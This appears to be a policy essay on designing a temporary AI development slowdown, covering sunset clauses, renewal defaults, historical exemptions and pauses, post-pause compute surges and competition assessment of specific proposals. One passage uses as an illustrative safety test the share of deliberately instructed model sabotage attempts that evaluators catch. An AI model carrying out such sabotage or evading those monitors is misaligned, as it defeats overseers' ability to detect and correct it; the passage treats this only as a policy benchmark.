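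Supporters of a slowdown might accept an end date to win votes. Underhill and Ayres cite a study of 1,025 bills in the Congress of 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of bills with time limits became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. The two groups of bills probably differed in other ways too. In Underhill and Ayres' own experiment, 1,639 American adults read about proposed health laws, some with time limits and some without. The time limits did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

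### Who benefits if nobody acts

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This default matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one.

| Terms | If nobody acts | What a company must do to keep a rule it likes |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | The rule continues | Block a repeal |
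| Fixed date, renewal by Congress | The rule ends | Win a new vote |
| Fixed date, renewal by an agency | The rule ends | Persuade the agency each time |
| Safety condition only | The rule continues | Prevent anyone from proving that developers have met the condition |

Whether an incumbent wants a limit to continue or expire by default depends on the limit. A leader that benefits from a freeze wants it to continue unless policymakers act to end it, but if a cap lets followers catch up, the same leader wants it to expire unless they renew it.

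Ending a rule by default also gives power to officials who dislike it. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* describes a 2025 order that makes federal energy regulations lapse unless agencies review and extend them. An agency can therefore end a regulation by not reviewing it. A slowdown law could guard against this by requiring the agency to publish a review before the deadline and letting anyone sue if it doesn't.

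An end date also changes how much a rule is worth to the companies that lobby for it. In Gersen's simplest case, a permanent law that brings a company a benefit v every year is worth v/(1 − δ), where δ is today's value of a dollar received next year. If a slowdown earns the leader an extra $1 billion a year and δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth $10 billion to it and a one-year law is worth $1 billion.

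That comparison assumes the one-year law ends after one year. If it has the same chance p of renewal every year, its value is v/(1 − δp). The law is worth $1.8 billion with a 50% chance of renewal and $6.9 billion with a 95% chance, which gives the leader nearly as much reason to lobby as if the law had no end date.

Gersen expects that smaller groups can afford to lobby over temporary laws because the stakes are lower. That might help start-ups, though they would have to raise the money again at each renewal. Politicians may also favour frequent renewals out of self-interest. Underhill and Ayres cite the law professor Rebecca Kysar's argument that legislators can use renewals to extract concessions from interest groups that fear losing a favourable law.

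The burden of proof can also help or hurt incumbents. Under an ordinary sunset clause, whoever wants to renew the limit must justify it. A safety condition can reverse this by keeping the limit until developers prove that their models are safe. That is sensible if a mistake would be catastrophic, but entrants may be unable to prove the safety of frontier models they have never been allowed to build.

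Renewal also depends on what would replace the rule. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and concludes that it depends on the underlying permanent policy, and on whether key legislators can accept it, rather than on the temporary policy. If the end of a slowdown would leave no safety rules at all, legislators might renew even a badly designed slowdown out of fear. If the law kept testing and embedded evaluators in place after the slowdown ended, legislators could reject the speed limit without losing those safeguards.

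### How often sunset clauses end anything

American states have used sunset clauses on a large scale since the 1970s, mainly for government agencies. According to the Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of reviews, and another 54 while moving or merging their work. An agency's chance of eventually closing is higher than 7%, because Texas reviews many agencies more than once.

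The national figure was similar. States closed about 13% of the agencies they reviewed between 1976 and 1989, according to *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, which adds that the agencies Texas closed were mostly minor. A survey cited by Underhill and Ayres found that twelve states gave up on the reviews, partly because of intense lobbying and the cost of the reviews.

Even closing an agency can change little. In 2025 Texas legislators declined to pass a bill to continue the state's Lottery Commission, so it closed, but they gave the lottery itself to another department.

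Congress has let some temporary laws expire and has repeatedly renewed others. Gersen reports that it kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit hardly affected hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employers' legal-service plans expire in 1992, and the ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years. In 2002, when private insurers were already returning to the market, Congress created a three-year federal backstop for terrorism insurance. It renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

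Gersen still favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks, because legislators know least at the start and may overreact to a frightening event. Repeated votes also let legislators punish a company that misled them the first time. Kysar (2011) replies that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The hiring credit supports Kysar's view, since Congress had the information and ignored it.

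The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a recent study by one of its own researchers that links sunset laws for agencies to a 27% to 60% rise in a state's economic output per person. That is implausibly large for a reform that closed mostly minor agencies. The study's advice on design is more believable. Sunset clauses seem to work when legislators are willing to let a rule lapse and have the staff to review it. Otherwise they become what the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* calls "symbolic deadlines".

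### An exemption that lapsed and one that lasted

In 1995, the EU began exempting shipping consortia from its ban on agreements between competitors. Shipping lines that shared space on their ships could use it better, and Macfarlanes' *European Commission removes safe harbour for shipping liners* (2023) explains that officials expected customers to receive a fair share of the savings. The exemption covered consortia with a combined market share below 30%.

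The EU's antitrust exemption for liner shipping consortia always had an end date. The European Commission extended it in 2014 and 2020, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Navigating uncharted waters*, and began another review in August 2022. This time it found that the exemption saved carriers very little. PortCalls' *EC ends liner shipping consortia antitrust exemption* reported that smaller carriers were also finding it harder to cooperate and compete with larger ones. The Commission concluded that the exemption was "no longer fit for purpose" (National Law Review's *No More Safe Harbor*) and let it expire on 25 April 2024. Carriers may still cooperate under the ordinary competition rules.

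The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempted American insurers from federal antitrust law, after the Supreme Court ruled that the law applied to them. The exemption covered the business of insurance where states regulated it, but not boycotts or coercion, as the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021) explains.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempted insurance from most antitrust law until 1948, and after that the law would apply only where states did not regulate the business. The states passed the necessary laws, so the exemption continued without another vote in Congress. In effect, the act made renewal mandatory on a condition that was easy to meet.

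Opponents then had to pass a repeal. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced repeal bills (Burns 2020, *House Passes Bill that Would Repeal Health Insurer Antitrust Exemption*). One passed over the objections of the health insurers' trade body (TechTarget, *Congress Repeals Anti-Trust Exemptions Over AHIP Objections*), and President Trump signed it on 13 January 2021. It removed the exemption only for health insurance, including dental insurance, so car and home insurers still have theirs.

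The end date probably helped in Europe, but ending the exemption still took 29 years and several renewals. The Commission could also end its exemption by itself, whereas the American repeal needed both houses of Congress and the president. If Congress gave AI developers an antitrust exemption for a slowdown, the exemption should expire no later than the slowdown does, because companies would otherwise keep the right to coordinate after the danger that justified it had passed.

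The 2021 law that ended health insurers' antitrust exemption still lets them share data on past losses and write standard policy forms, provided they do not agree to use the forms, according to Jones Day's *New Law Eliminates 75-Year-Old Antitrust Exemption for Business of Health Insurance* (2021). This is a useful model for AI companies, which could keep sharing incident reports and test methods after losing permission to agree on the speed of development.

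### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria might acquire genes from cancer-causing viruses and spread them. The pause was voluntary and had no end date, and was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could contain them.

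About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, while the most dangerous should wait. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in June 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

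The new rules allowed a newcomer to compete. Genentech, founded in 1976, produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978 using genes that chemists had built from scratch. The guidelines were stricter about genes taken from human cells, so a rival team from Harvard had to work in a high-security laboratory in England.

The second pause began in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. The US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later made exceptions for ten of them.

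The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took three years. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and a health department panel began reviewing risky proposals one by one before NIH could fund them. Finishing this procedure did not show that the experiments were safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension until officials had written a stricter policy.

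Both cases support replacing a general pause with graded rules, and the gain-of-function pause shows the risk of setting conditions that officials can meet on paper. The cases are much less useful for judging entrenchment, because the laboratories had no customers to earn money from while they waited and could not stockpile anything comparable to AI chips.

### The surge when a pause ends

During a pause in training, companies can keep buying chips and using them to serve customers, and their researchers can keep having ideas. When the pause ends, a company can use all of these chips and ideas in one training run and skip the intermediate models that evaluators would otherwise have studied.

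Suppose a leader has a million chips and an entrant has 100,000 when a 12-month pause begins. During the pause, the leader uses its income to double its chips, while the entrant can afford only 20,000 more. The leader's researchers also discover how to get twice as much from each chip. The leader's training power has then quadrupled, going from 10 times the entrant's to about 33 times.

The table compares three remedies. A stepped exit lets every company use a quarter of its chips for training in the first three months, then half, three quarters and all of them. A stockpile limit lets the leader train with only 10% more chips than it had before the pause, but exempts the entrant. The third remedy, publication, shares the leader's discovery with the entrant.

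| How the pause ends | Leader's training power in the first three months | Leader's advantage over the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4 | 33 to 1 |
| Stepped exit | 1 | 33 to 1 |
| Stockpile limit | 2.2 | 18 to 1 |
| Publication | 4 | 17 to 1 |
| All three | 0.55 | 9 to 1 |

A stepped exit does the most for safety, because evaluators can examine the first new models before anyone trains larger ones, but it does not improve the entrant's relative position. It would also fit easily with an AI Futures Project proposal, in which Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing a pause by making companies use all their compute to serve customers, as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. Officials could end such a pause by gradually lowering the required share from 100%.

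A stockpile limit should apply to the chips a company uses for training rather than the chips it buys, because customers benefit from the extra capacity during the slowdown. Inspectors would have to include chips that the leader rents or lends to a partner, though they have no equivalent way to count the ideas a company stockpiles.

Publication spreads ideas, but the leader's researchers may withhold their best ones until the pause ends. Lifland and colleagues propose a duty to publish for safety compute. Extending that duty to all research done during a pause would help entrants more, but it would also enlarge the surge by letting more companies join it. The extension should therefore come with a stepped exit.

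The surge could be smaller than in this example, because investors may buy fewer chips if they cannot profit from new models for a long time. But a short pause with a certain end gives them little reason to cut their purchases. Gersen notes that companies may not make costly changes in response to a law they expect to lapse. A developer facing a 12-month pause would probably keep its training team and chip orders. The fixed end date that limits entrenchment therefore also helps companies prepare for a surge.

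*After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep changing behaviour after they expire, even where compliance does not depend on enforcement. Some of these effects can be welcome, such as when companies that built good monitoring during a slowdown choose to keep it.

### A sample clause

A slowdown law could combine these ideas as follows:

- The limit lasts 12 months, or less if evaluators confirm earlier that developers have met the safety test.
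- By the end of month 9, a reviewer independent of the agency that runs the slowdown publishes a safety review and a competition review, which examines whether the rule has widened the incumbents' lead.
- The agency may renew the limit once, for at most 12 months, if developers have not met the safety test. It must publish its reasons and respond to both reviews. If it does nothing, the limit ends.
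- After month 24, only a fresh vote in Congress can continue the limit.
- Whenever the limit ends, it ends in steps over a year. Testing and embedded evaluators remain.

An inspector general, who audits a department from within but reports independently, could do the reviewing. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that inspectors general check whether costly regulations have worked as promised.

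For the leader that gains $1 billion a year, this limit is worth at most $1.9 billion before the fresh vote, compared with $10 billion for a permanent limit. Incumbents would still lobby the agency in year one and Congress in year two.

**The agency can renew the limit if developers have not met the safety test.** Suppose the test requires evaluators to catch 95% of the acts of sabotage that they secretly instruct a model to attempt, and after 9 months they catch 80%. If the competition review finds that a freeze has widened the leader's advantage, the agency should change the limit, for instance to a cap at the leader's level, unless that level is dangerous. Ending the limit would help competitors but leave the safety problem unsolved.

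By month 24, the evaluators catch 90%. The agency cannot renew the limit again, so Congress must decide whether to extend it. If Congress passes nothing, the limit begins to lift even though the models have failed the test.

That is the main drawback of the clause, and people who expect a catastrophe within a few years will reasonably find it unacceptable. The limit could instead continue until Congress votes to end it, but then a leading developer that benefits from the limit would only have to prevent a vote. It would be better to guarantee a vote. Gersen notes that Senator Edward Kennedy proposed something similar in 1979 for reviews of federal agencies. If committees did not act on the president's recommendations within a year, both houses would have voted on them automatically. A future Congress could change its procedures to avoid the vote, but it would have to do so in public.

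The evaluators may need a leading developer's internal models and incident records to run the test. The developer has a reason to withhold evidence that models are safe if it profits from the limit, and evidence that they are dangerous if it wants to train again.

A company that withholds evidence should stay under the limit until 90 days after it hands the evidence over, while the agency decides about everyone else using the evidence it has. A leader that withheld evidence to prolong the freeze would then be the only one still frozen, and one that did so to hide a danger would gain nothing from the delay. This penalty should be able to continue past month 24, because otherwise a company could wait for it to expire. A judge should decide any dispute about whether the company has handed over enough.

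Entrants need different treatment because they may have no frontier model to test. The agency should run the shared test on the leader's model, publish the result and let entrants rely on it until they have their own models. If the agency cannot judge whether anyone's models are safe without the missing evidence, it should use its one renewal. An uncooperative leader could then delay its rivals by up to a year, so embedded evaluators should collect the evidence from the first month instead of asking for it in the ninth.

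## Checking a complete proposal for its effect on competition

A slowdown can protect incumbents even if each part of it looks fair. Suppose an entrant has $600 million and spends $50 million a month, so its money lasts a year. It waits three months for permission to train, two for chips and three for a safety test. It could absorb any one of these delays, but together they leave four months for a training run that takes six. If the entrant could reserve chips and book its test while waiting for permission, the total delay could fall to about three months.

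Someone therefore has to examine the whole proposal, first as a draft and again while it is in force, and that requires a definite text. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would involve, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't appear.

### The OECD's checklist

Governments already have a method for checking whether ordinary regulations harm competition. The OECD's *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017), from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is meant for officials with no special training in economics. Its checklist covers four ways a rule can restrict competition:

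- limiting the number or range of suppliers;
- limiting what suppliers can do to compete;
- weakening their incentive to compete;
- limiting the choices or information available to customers.

Officials begin with a simple initial assessment. If it raises significant concerns, they do a full one and look for an alternative that restricts competition less but still achieves the policy's aim. The OECD advises them to start well before the text is nearly final. It cites 15 American regulatory analyses that cost $10 million in total and led to revisions with an estimated net benefit of about $10 billion. The effects of an AI slowdown would be harder to predict, but an assessment would still cost very little compared with what is at stake.

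National versions of the checklist are more specific. Singapore's version, the CCCS's *Competition Impact Assessment Checklist*, mentions licensing schemes and anything that significantly raises the cost of entering or leaving a market. UK government guidelines call for an in-depth assessment if a policy has any of four effects similar to those above.

Any slowdown would fail this initial screen, because its purpose is to limit what developers can do. The full assessment is more useful because it can compare designs that reduce the danger by similar amounts but restrict competition differently.

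### Judging a draft

An assessor first has to forecast what would happen without the rule, because judging whether a rule is neutral in effect means comparing it with having no rule. An antitrust agency's staff would be better placed to do this than the agency that runs the slowdown, which would be judging its own work.

The check needs more than one forecast. The Straits Times reported that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. How much this speedup widens the lead depends on whether rivals get the same help. In the earlier example, after a year without a rule, a lead of 6 units either stayed at 6 or grew to 18.

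Suppose the leader is 9 units ahead after a year of the slowdown. If its lead would have stayed at 6 units without the rule, the rule has widened it by 3, but if the lead would have grown to 18, the rule has narrowed it by 9. Comparing the lead before and after the rule cannot show which is true. The assessor should publish both forecasts before the rule starts, so that nobody can pick the convenient one later.

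The assessor can then work through five questions about the draft:

1. **Whom does it bind?** The assessor should apply the text to several invented companies, like the four used earlier to compare thresholds, and see which ones it covers.
2. **Whom does it exempt?** This includes exemptions for models already on sale. An exemption on paper may also be worth less than it appears. An article in Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether the $500 million revenue thresholds in current laws really spare them compliance work. The assessor should ask exempt companies what they spend and why. A bank might, for instance, demand the same safety documents from every supplier.
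3. **Who gets the scarce permissions?** These could be rights to train, reserved chips or places in a testing queue. The assessor should estimate what each is worth and who would receive it.
4. **Who controls the tests?** The assessor needs to know who writes them, interprets them and hears appeals, and whether rivals will see one another's plans.
5. **What happens at the end?** The answer depends on who must act to renew the rule, and on what companies can stockpile in the meantime.

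If the proposal includes a publicly funded developer, the assessor should also check whether state support gives it an unfair advantage. The OECD has a separate five-step method for this.

### Signs of entrenchment

Harm to competition can include reduced choice, quality and innovation as well as higher prices, according to the International Competition Network (2025), which brings together competition authorities. For example, the price of an AI subscription could stay at $20 a month throughout a slowdown while the model improved far more slowly than it would have with stronger competition.

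| Sign | Who could collect it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Months between the leader and its followers | The testing agency | Errors in the scores can be larger than the gap |
| Number of developers near the frontier | The testing agency | The count depends on the meaning of "near" |
| Shares of revenue | Antitrust agencies | Free open-weight models earn nothing |
| Shares of compute | Embedded evaluators and cloud companies | Officials may count rented chips twice or miss them |
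| Prices and profit margins | Antitrust agencies | Both can change for reasons unrelated to competition |
| Waiting times for tests | The testing body | Averages leave out companies that are still waiting or gave up |
| Gap between internal and released models | Embedded evaluators | A company may hold a model back because it is unsafe |

The number of months between developers is the most direct measure of the lead, but it is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model covered more than five months of progress. Parekh reports that Amodei said American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so most real changes in the lead would be smaller than the error. The agency could reduce the error by giving both companies' models the same new tests on the same day.

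The number of developers near the frontier has a similar problem. If "near" means within one month of the leader, there may be no other developer to count. If it means within six months, the count may include every large American laboratory and stay the same even as the leader pulls away. The agency should choose at least two limits before the slowdown starts and report the count for each.

Margins are hard to interpret in a young industry. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. A newly profitable company can expect its margins to rise as it grows, with or without a slowdown. Anthropic's stock market listing in November means it must publish regular accounts, but an agency would need legal power to demand comparable figures from private companies.

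A rule can also lower prices without making it easier for new developers to enter the market. Requiring developers to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers would probably have this effect. Under such a rule, falling prices would be weak evidence of competition.

Waiting times for tests need to be broken down by company. Suppose incumbents complete nine tests after waiting 10 days for each, while a newcomer is still in the queue after 90 days. The average wait for completed tests is 10 days, which leaves out the newcomer's delay.

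Publishing all these figures could harm competition. According to the Latvian edition of the OECD's toolkit, *Konkurences novērtēšanas metodiskais līdzeklis* (2019), rules that make suppliers publish their output, prices, sales or costs can weaken competition. Developers that could see their rivals' compute and margins every month would find it easier to avoid competing. The agency should collect the figures in confidence and publish only totals or broad ranges.

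### What a concentration index misses

Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of revenue. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares used in the tobacco study, is then:

1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the smallest developer leaves and its customers spread among the others in proportion to their size, the remaining shares are 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, and the index rises to about 3,580. If all its customers go to the leader instead, the index rises to 3,800.

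The result depends on what counts as the market. If free open-weight models from a single supplier account for a fifth of all use, and the four companies divide the rest in the same proportions as before, an index based on use is 2,320. An incumbent will want officials to include those models, and a struggling start-up will want them left out.

Even when the market is defined correctly, the index covers only what companies sell now. It can stay the same while the leader gets much further ahead with unreleased models. In this example, every developer's market share stays constant for a year. The scores use a scale on which the frontier normally rises by 15 points a year.

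| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Leader's best released model | 160 | 165 |
| Nearest rival's best released model | 157 | 163 |
| Leader's best internal model | 163 | 180 |
| Nearest rival's best internal model | 160 | 165 |
| Gap between released models | 3 points, or 2.4 months | 2 points, or 1.6 months |
| Gap between internal models | 3 points, or 2.4 months | 15 points, or 12 months |

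The leader could release a model that is a year ahead of anything its rival has, even though the rival seems to customers to be catching up.

In Gan's model, a developer 1.6 months ahead of two equal rivals would have about a 36% chance of winning the commercial prize, only slightly better than one in three. With a 12-month lead, its chance would be 55%. These figures are only illustrative because they depend on the assumed strength of the contest.

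A developer's internal models could be far ahead of the ones it has released. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. The pause may well be the right decision for safety, but it also gives rivals a chance to win customers with their own new models and makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far ahead Anthropic is.

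An unreleased model can widen its developer's lead if it runs research experiments every day, but it gives little advantage while it sits in secure storage. A developer may also hold back internal use, as Anthropic did when it delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times. Embedded evaluators should therefore record how a company uses each internal model as well as the model's score.

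### Two real proposals

Amodei calls his November principles an early outline, and Lifland and colleagues describe their August plan as tentative. Both would need much more detail to become law. The table applies the main questions to Amodei's principles and to the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute.

| | Amodei's principles | AI Futures Project's compute shares |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies at or near the frontier | Frontier companies, all by the same percentages |
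| What becomes scarce | Permission to train or release highly capable models | Compute for capability research |
| Who checks | Government agencies or testers they license, with evaluators inside companies | Outside auditors with extensive access |
| Main risk for entrants | An agency could block a training run | A company without customers could not use most of its chips |
| What a law would still have to settle | How near the frontier a company must be, and how quickly the agency must decide | Whether new companies are exempt, and who chooses the auditors |

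The effect of **Amodei's principles** on competition depends heavily on how the agency behaves. Parekh argues that the testing rules and capability thresholds together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the government could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Licensing is one of the warning signs on Singapore's checklist. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was easier on entrants but weaker on safety.

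Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. For a start-up, the most useful part of that process would be a firm deadline.

The proposed waiting period probably matters less for competition. Gould and Bostock (2026) report in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that, in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. A leader can keep using its older models while it waits, so it loses little of its lead.

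The wording of a proposal could still favour either leading developers or followers. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A law with the same wording would spare followers, but a company cannot know whether its model advances the frontier if its rivals hide theirs. An agency would have to tell it, which would reveal something about those rivals.

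Amodei rejects the trade that Sacks accused the companies of seeking. He writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. This removes one possible advantage for incumbents, but dividing responsibility could create a smaller one. If courts often held customers partly at fault, customers might choose large developers, much as websites chose large vendors under the GDPR.

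The compute shares have a more obvious flaw, because a newcomer without customers cannot use 70% of its compute to serve them. Exempting such newcomers from the 70% minimum would fix this. The limit on capability research should still apply to them, because otherwise a well-funded newcomer could use all its chips to try to overtake the leaders.

The government should repeat the competition assessment whenever it adjusts the percentages. Each adjustment would also be an opportunity for lobbying, since a company with many customers could meet a higher minimum for customer service much more easily than its smaller rivals could.

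An assessor could therefore predict the effects of the compute shares fairly well from a finished draft. The effects of Amodei's principles would depend much more on the agency's later decisions, so monitoring after adoption would matter more.

### What to do about a bad result

The OECD recommends specific and transparent criteria for competition assessments. A slowdown law could, for example, require a review if, for two quarters in a row, the gap between internal models exceeds the highest no-rule forecast by more than three months, or if any newcomer waits more than 60 days for a test. These signs should trigger a review rather than an automatic change, because a company could manipulate them and all of them contain errors.

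The right response depends on the cause. If newcomers wait too long for tests, the government should pay for more evaluators, which helps competition without weakening the tests. If the leading developer has pulled further ahead by secretly breaking a freeze, stricter enforcement helps both competition and safety. Other changes can help one but harm the other.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Effect on safety |
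|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers with weak models | The threshold covers companies that pose little danger | Small, if officials keep testing their models |
| Raise the threshold for everyone | The limit is stricter than the danger requires | Weaker, if the danger turns out to be greater than officials thought |
| Enlarge the newcomers' reserve | Incumbents hold nearly all permissions | Somewhat weaker if it adds a frontier developer, and more so if total permissions rise |
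| Order access to chips | Newcomers have permission but no computing power | Small below a capability cap, but weaker if it increases total capability research |
| Order access to safety methods | Newcomers can't meet the tests | Stronger, unless the methods also make models more capable |
| End the slowdown early | The rule does more harm than good | Weaker for as long as the danger remains |

Ending the limit early may not help newcomers much, because a leader with stockpiled chips and ideas could pull further ahead as soon as it ended. The reviewer should first look for a change that keeps the same level of safety, such as moving permissions from incumbents to newcomers or replacing a freeze with a cap that holds back only the leader.

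The law should also specify what happens when the competition and safety reviews conflict. After a bad competition review, the agency could change how it divides permissions or whom it exempts, but it should not raise the permitted level of danger unless the safety reviewers agree. Without this condition, a leading developer that wanted the slowdown to end could refuse to rent chips to newcomers, wait for a bad competition review, and then argue that its own dominance showed the slowdown had failed.
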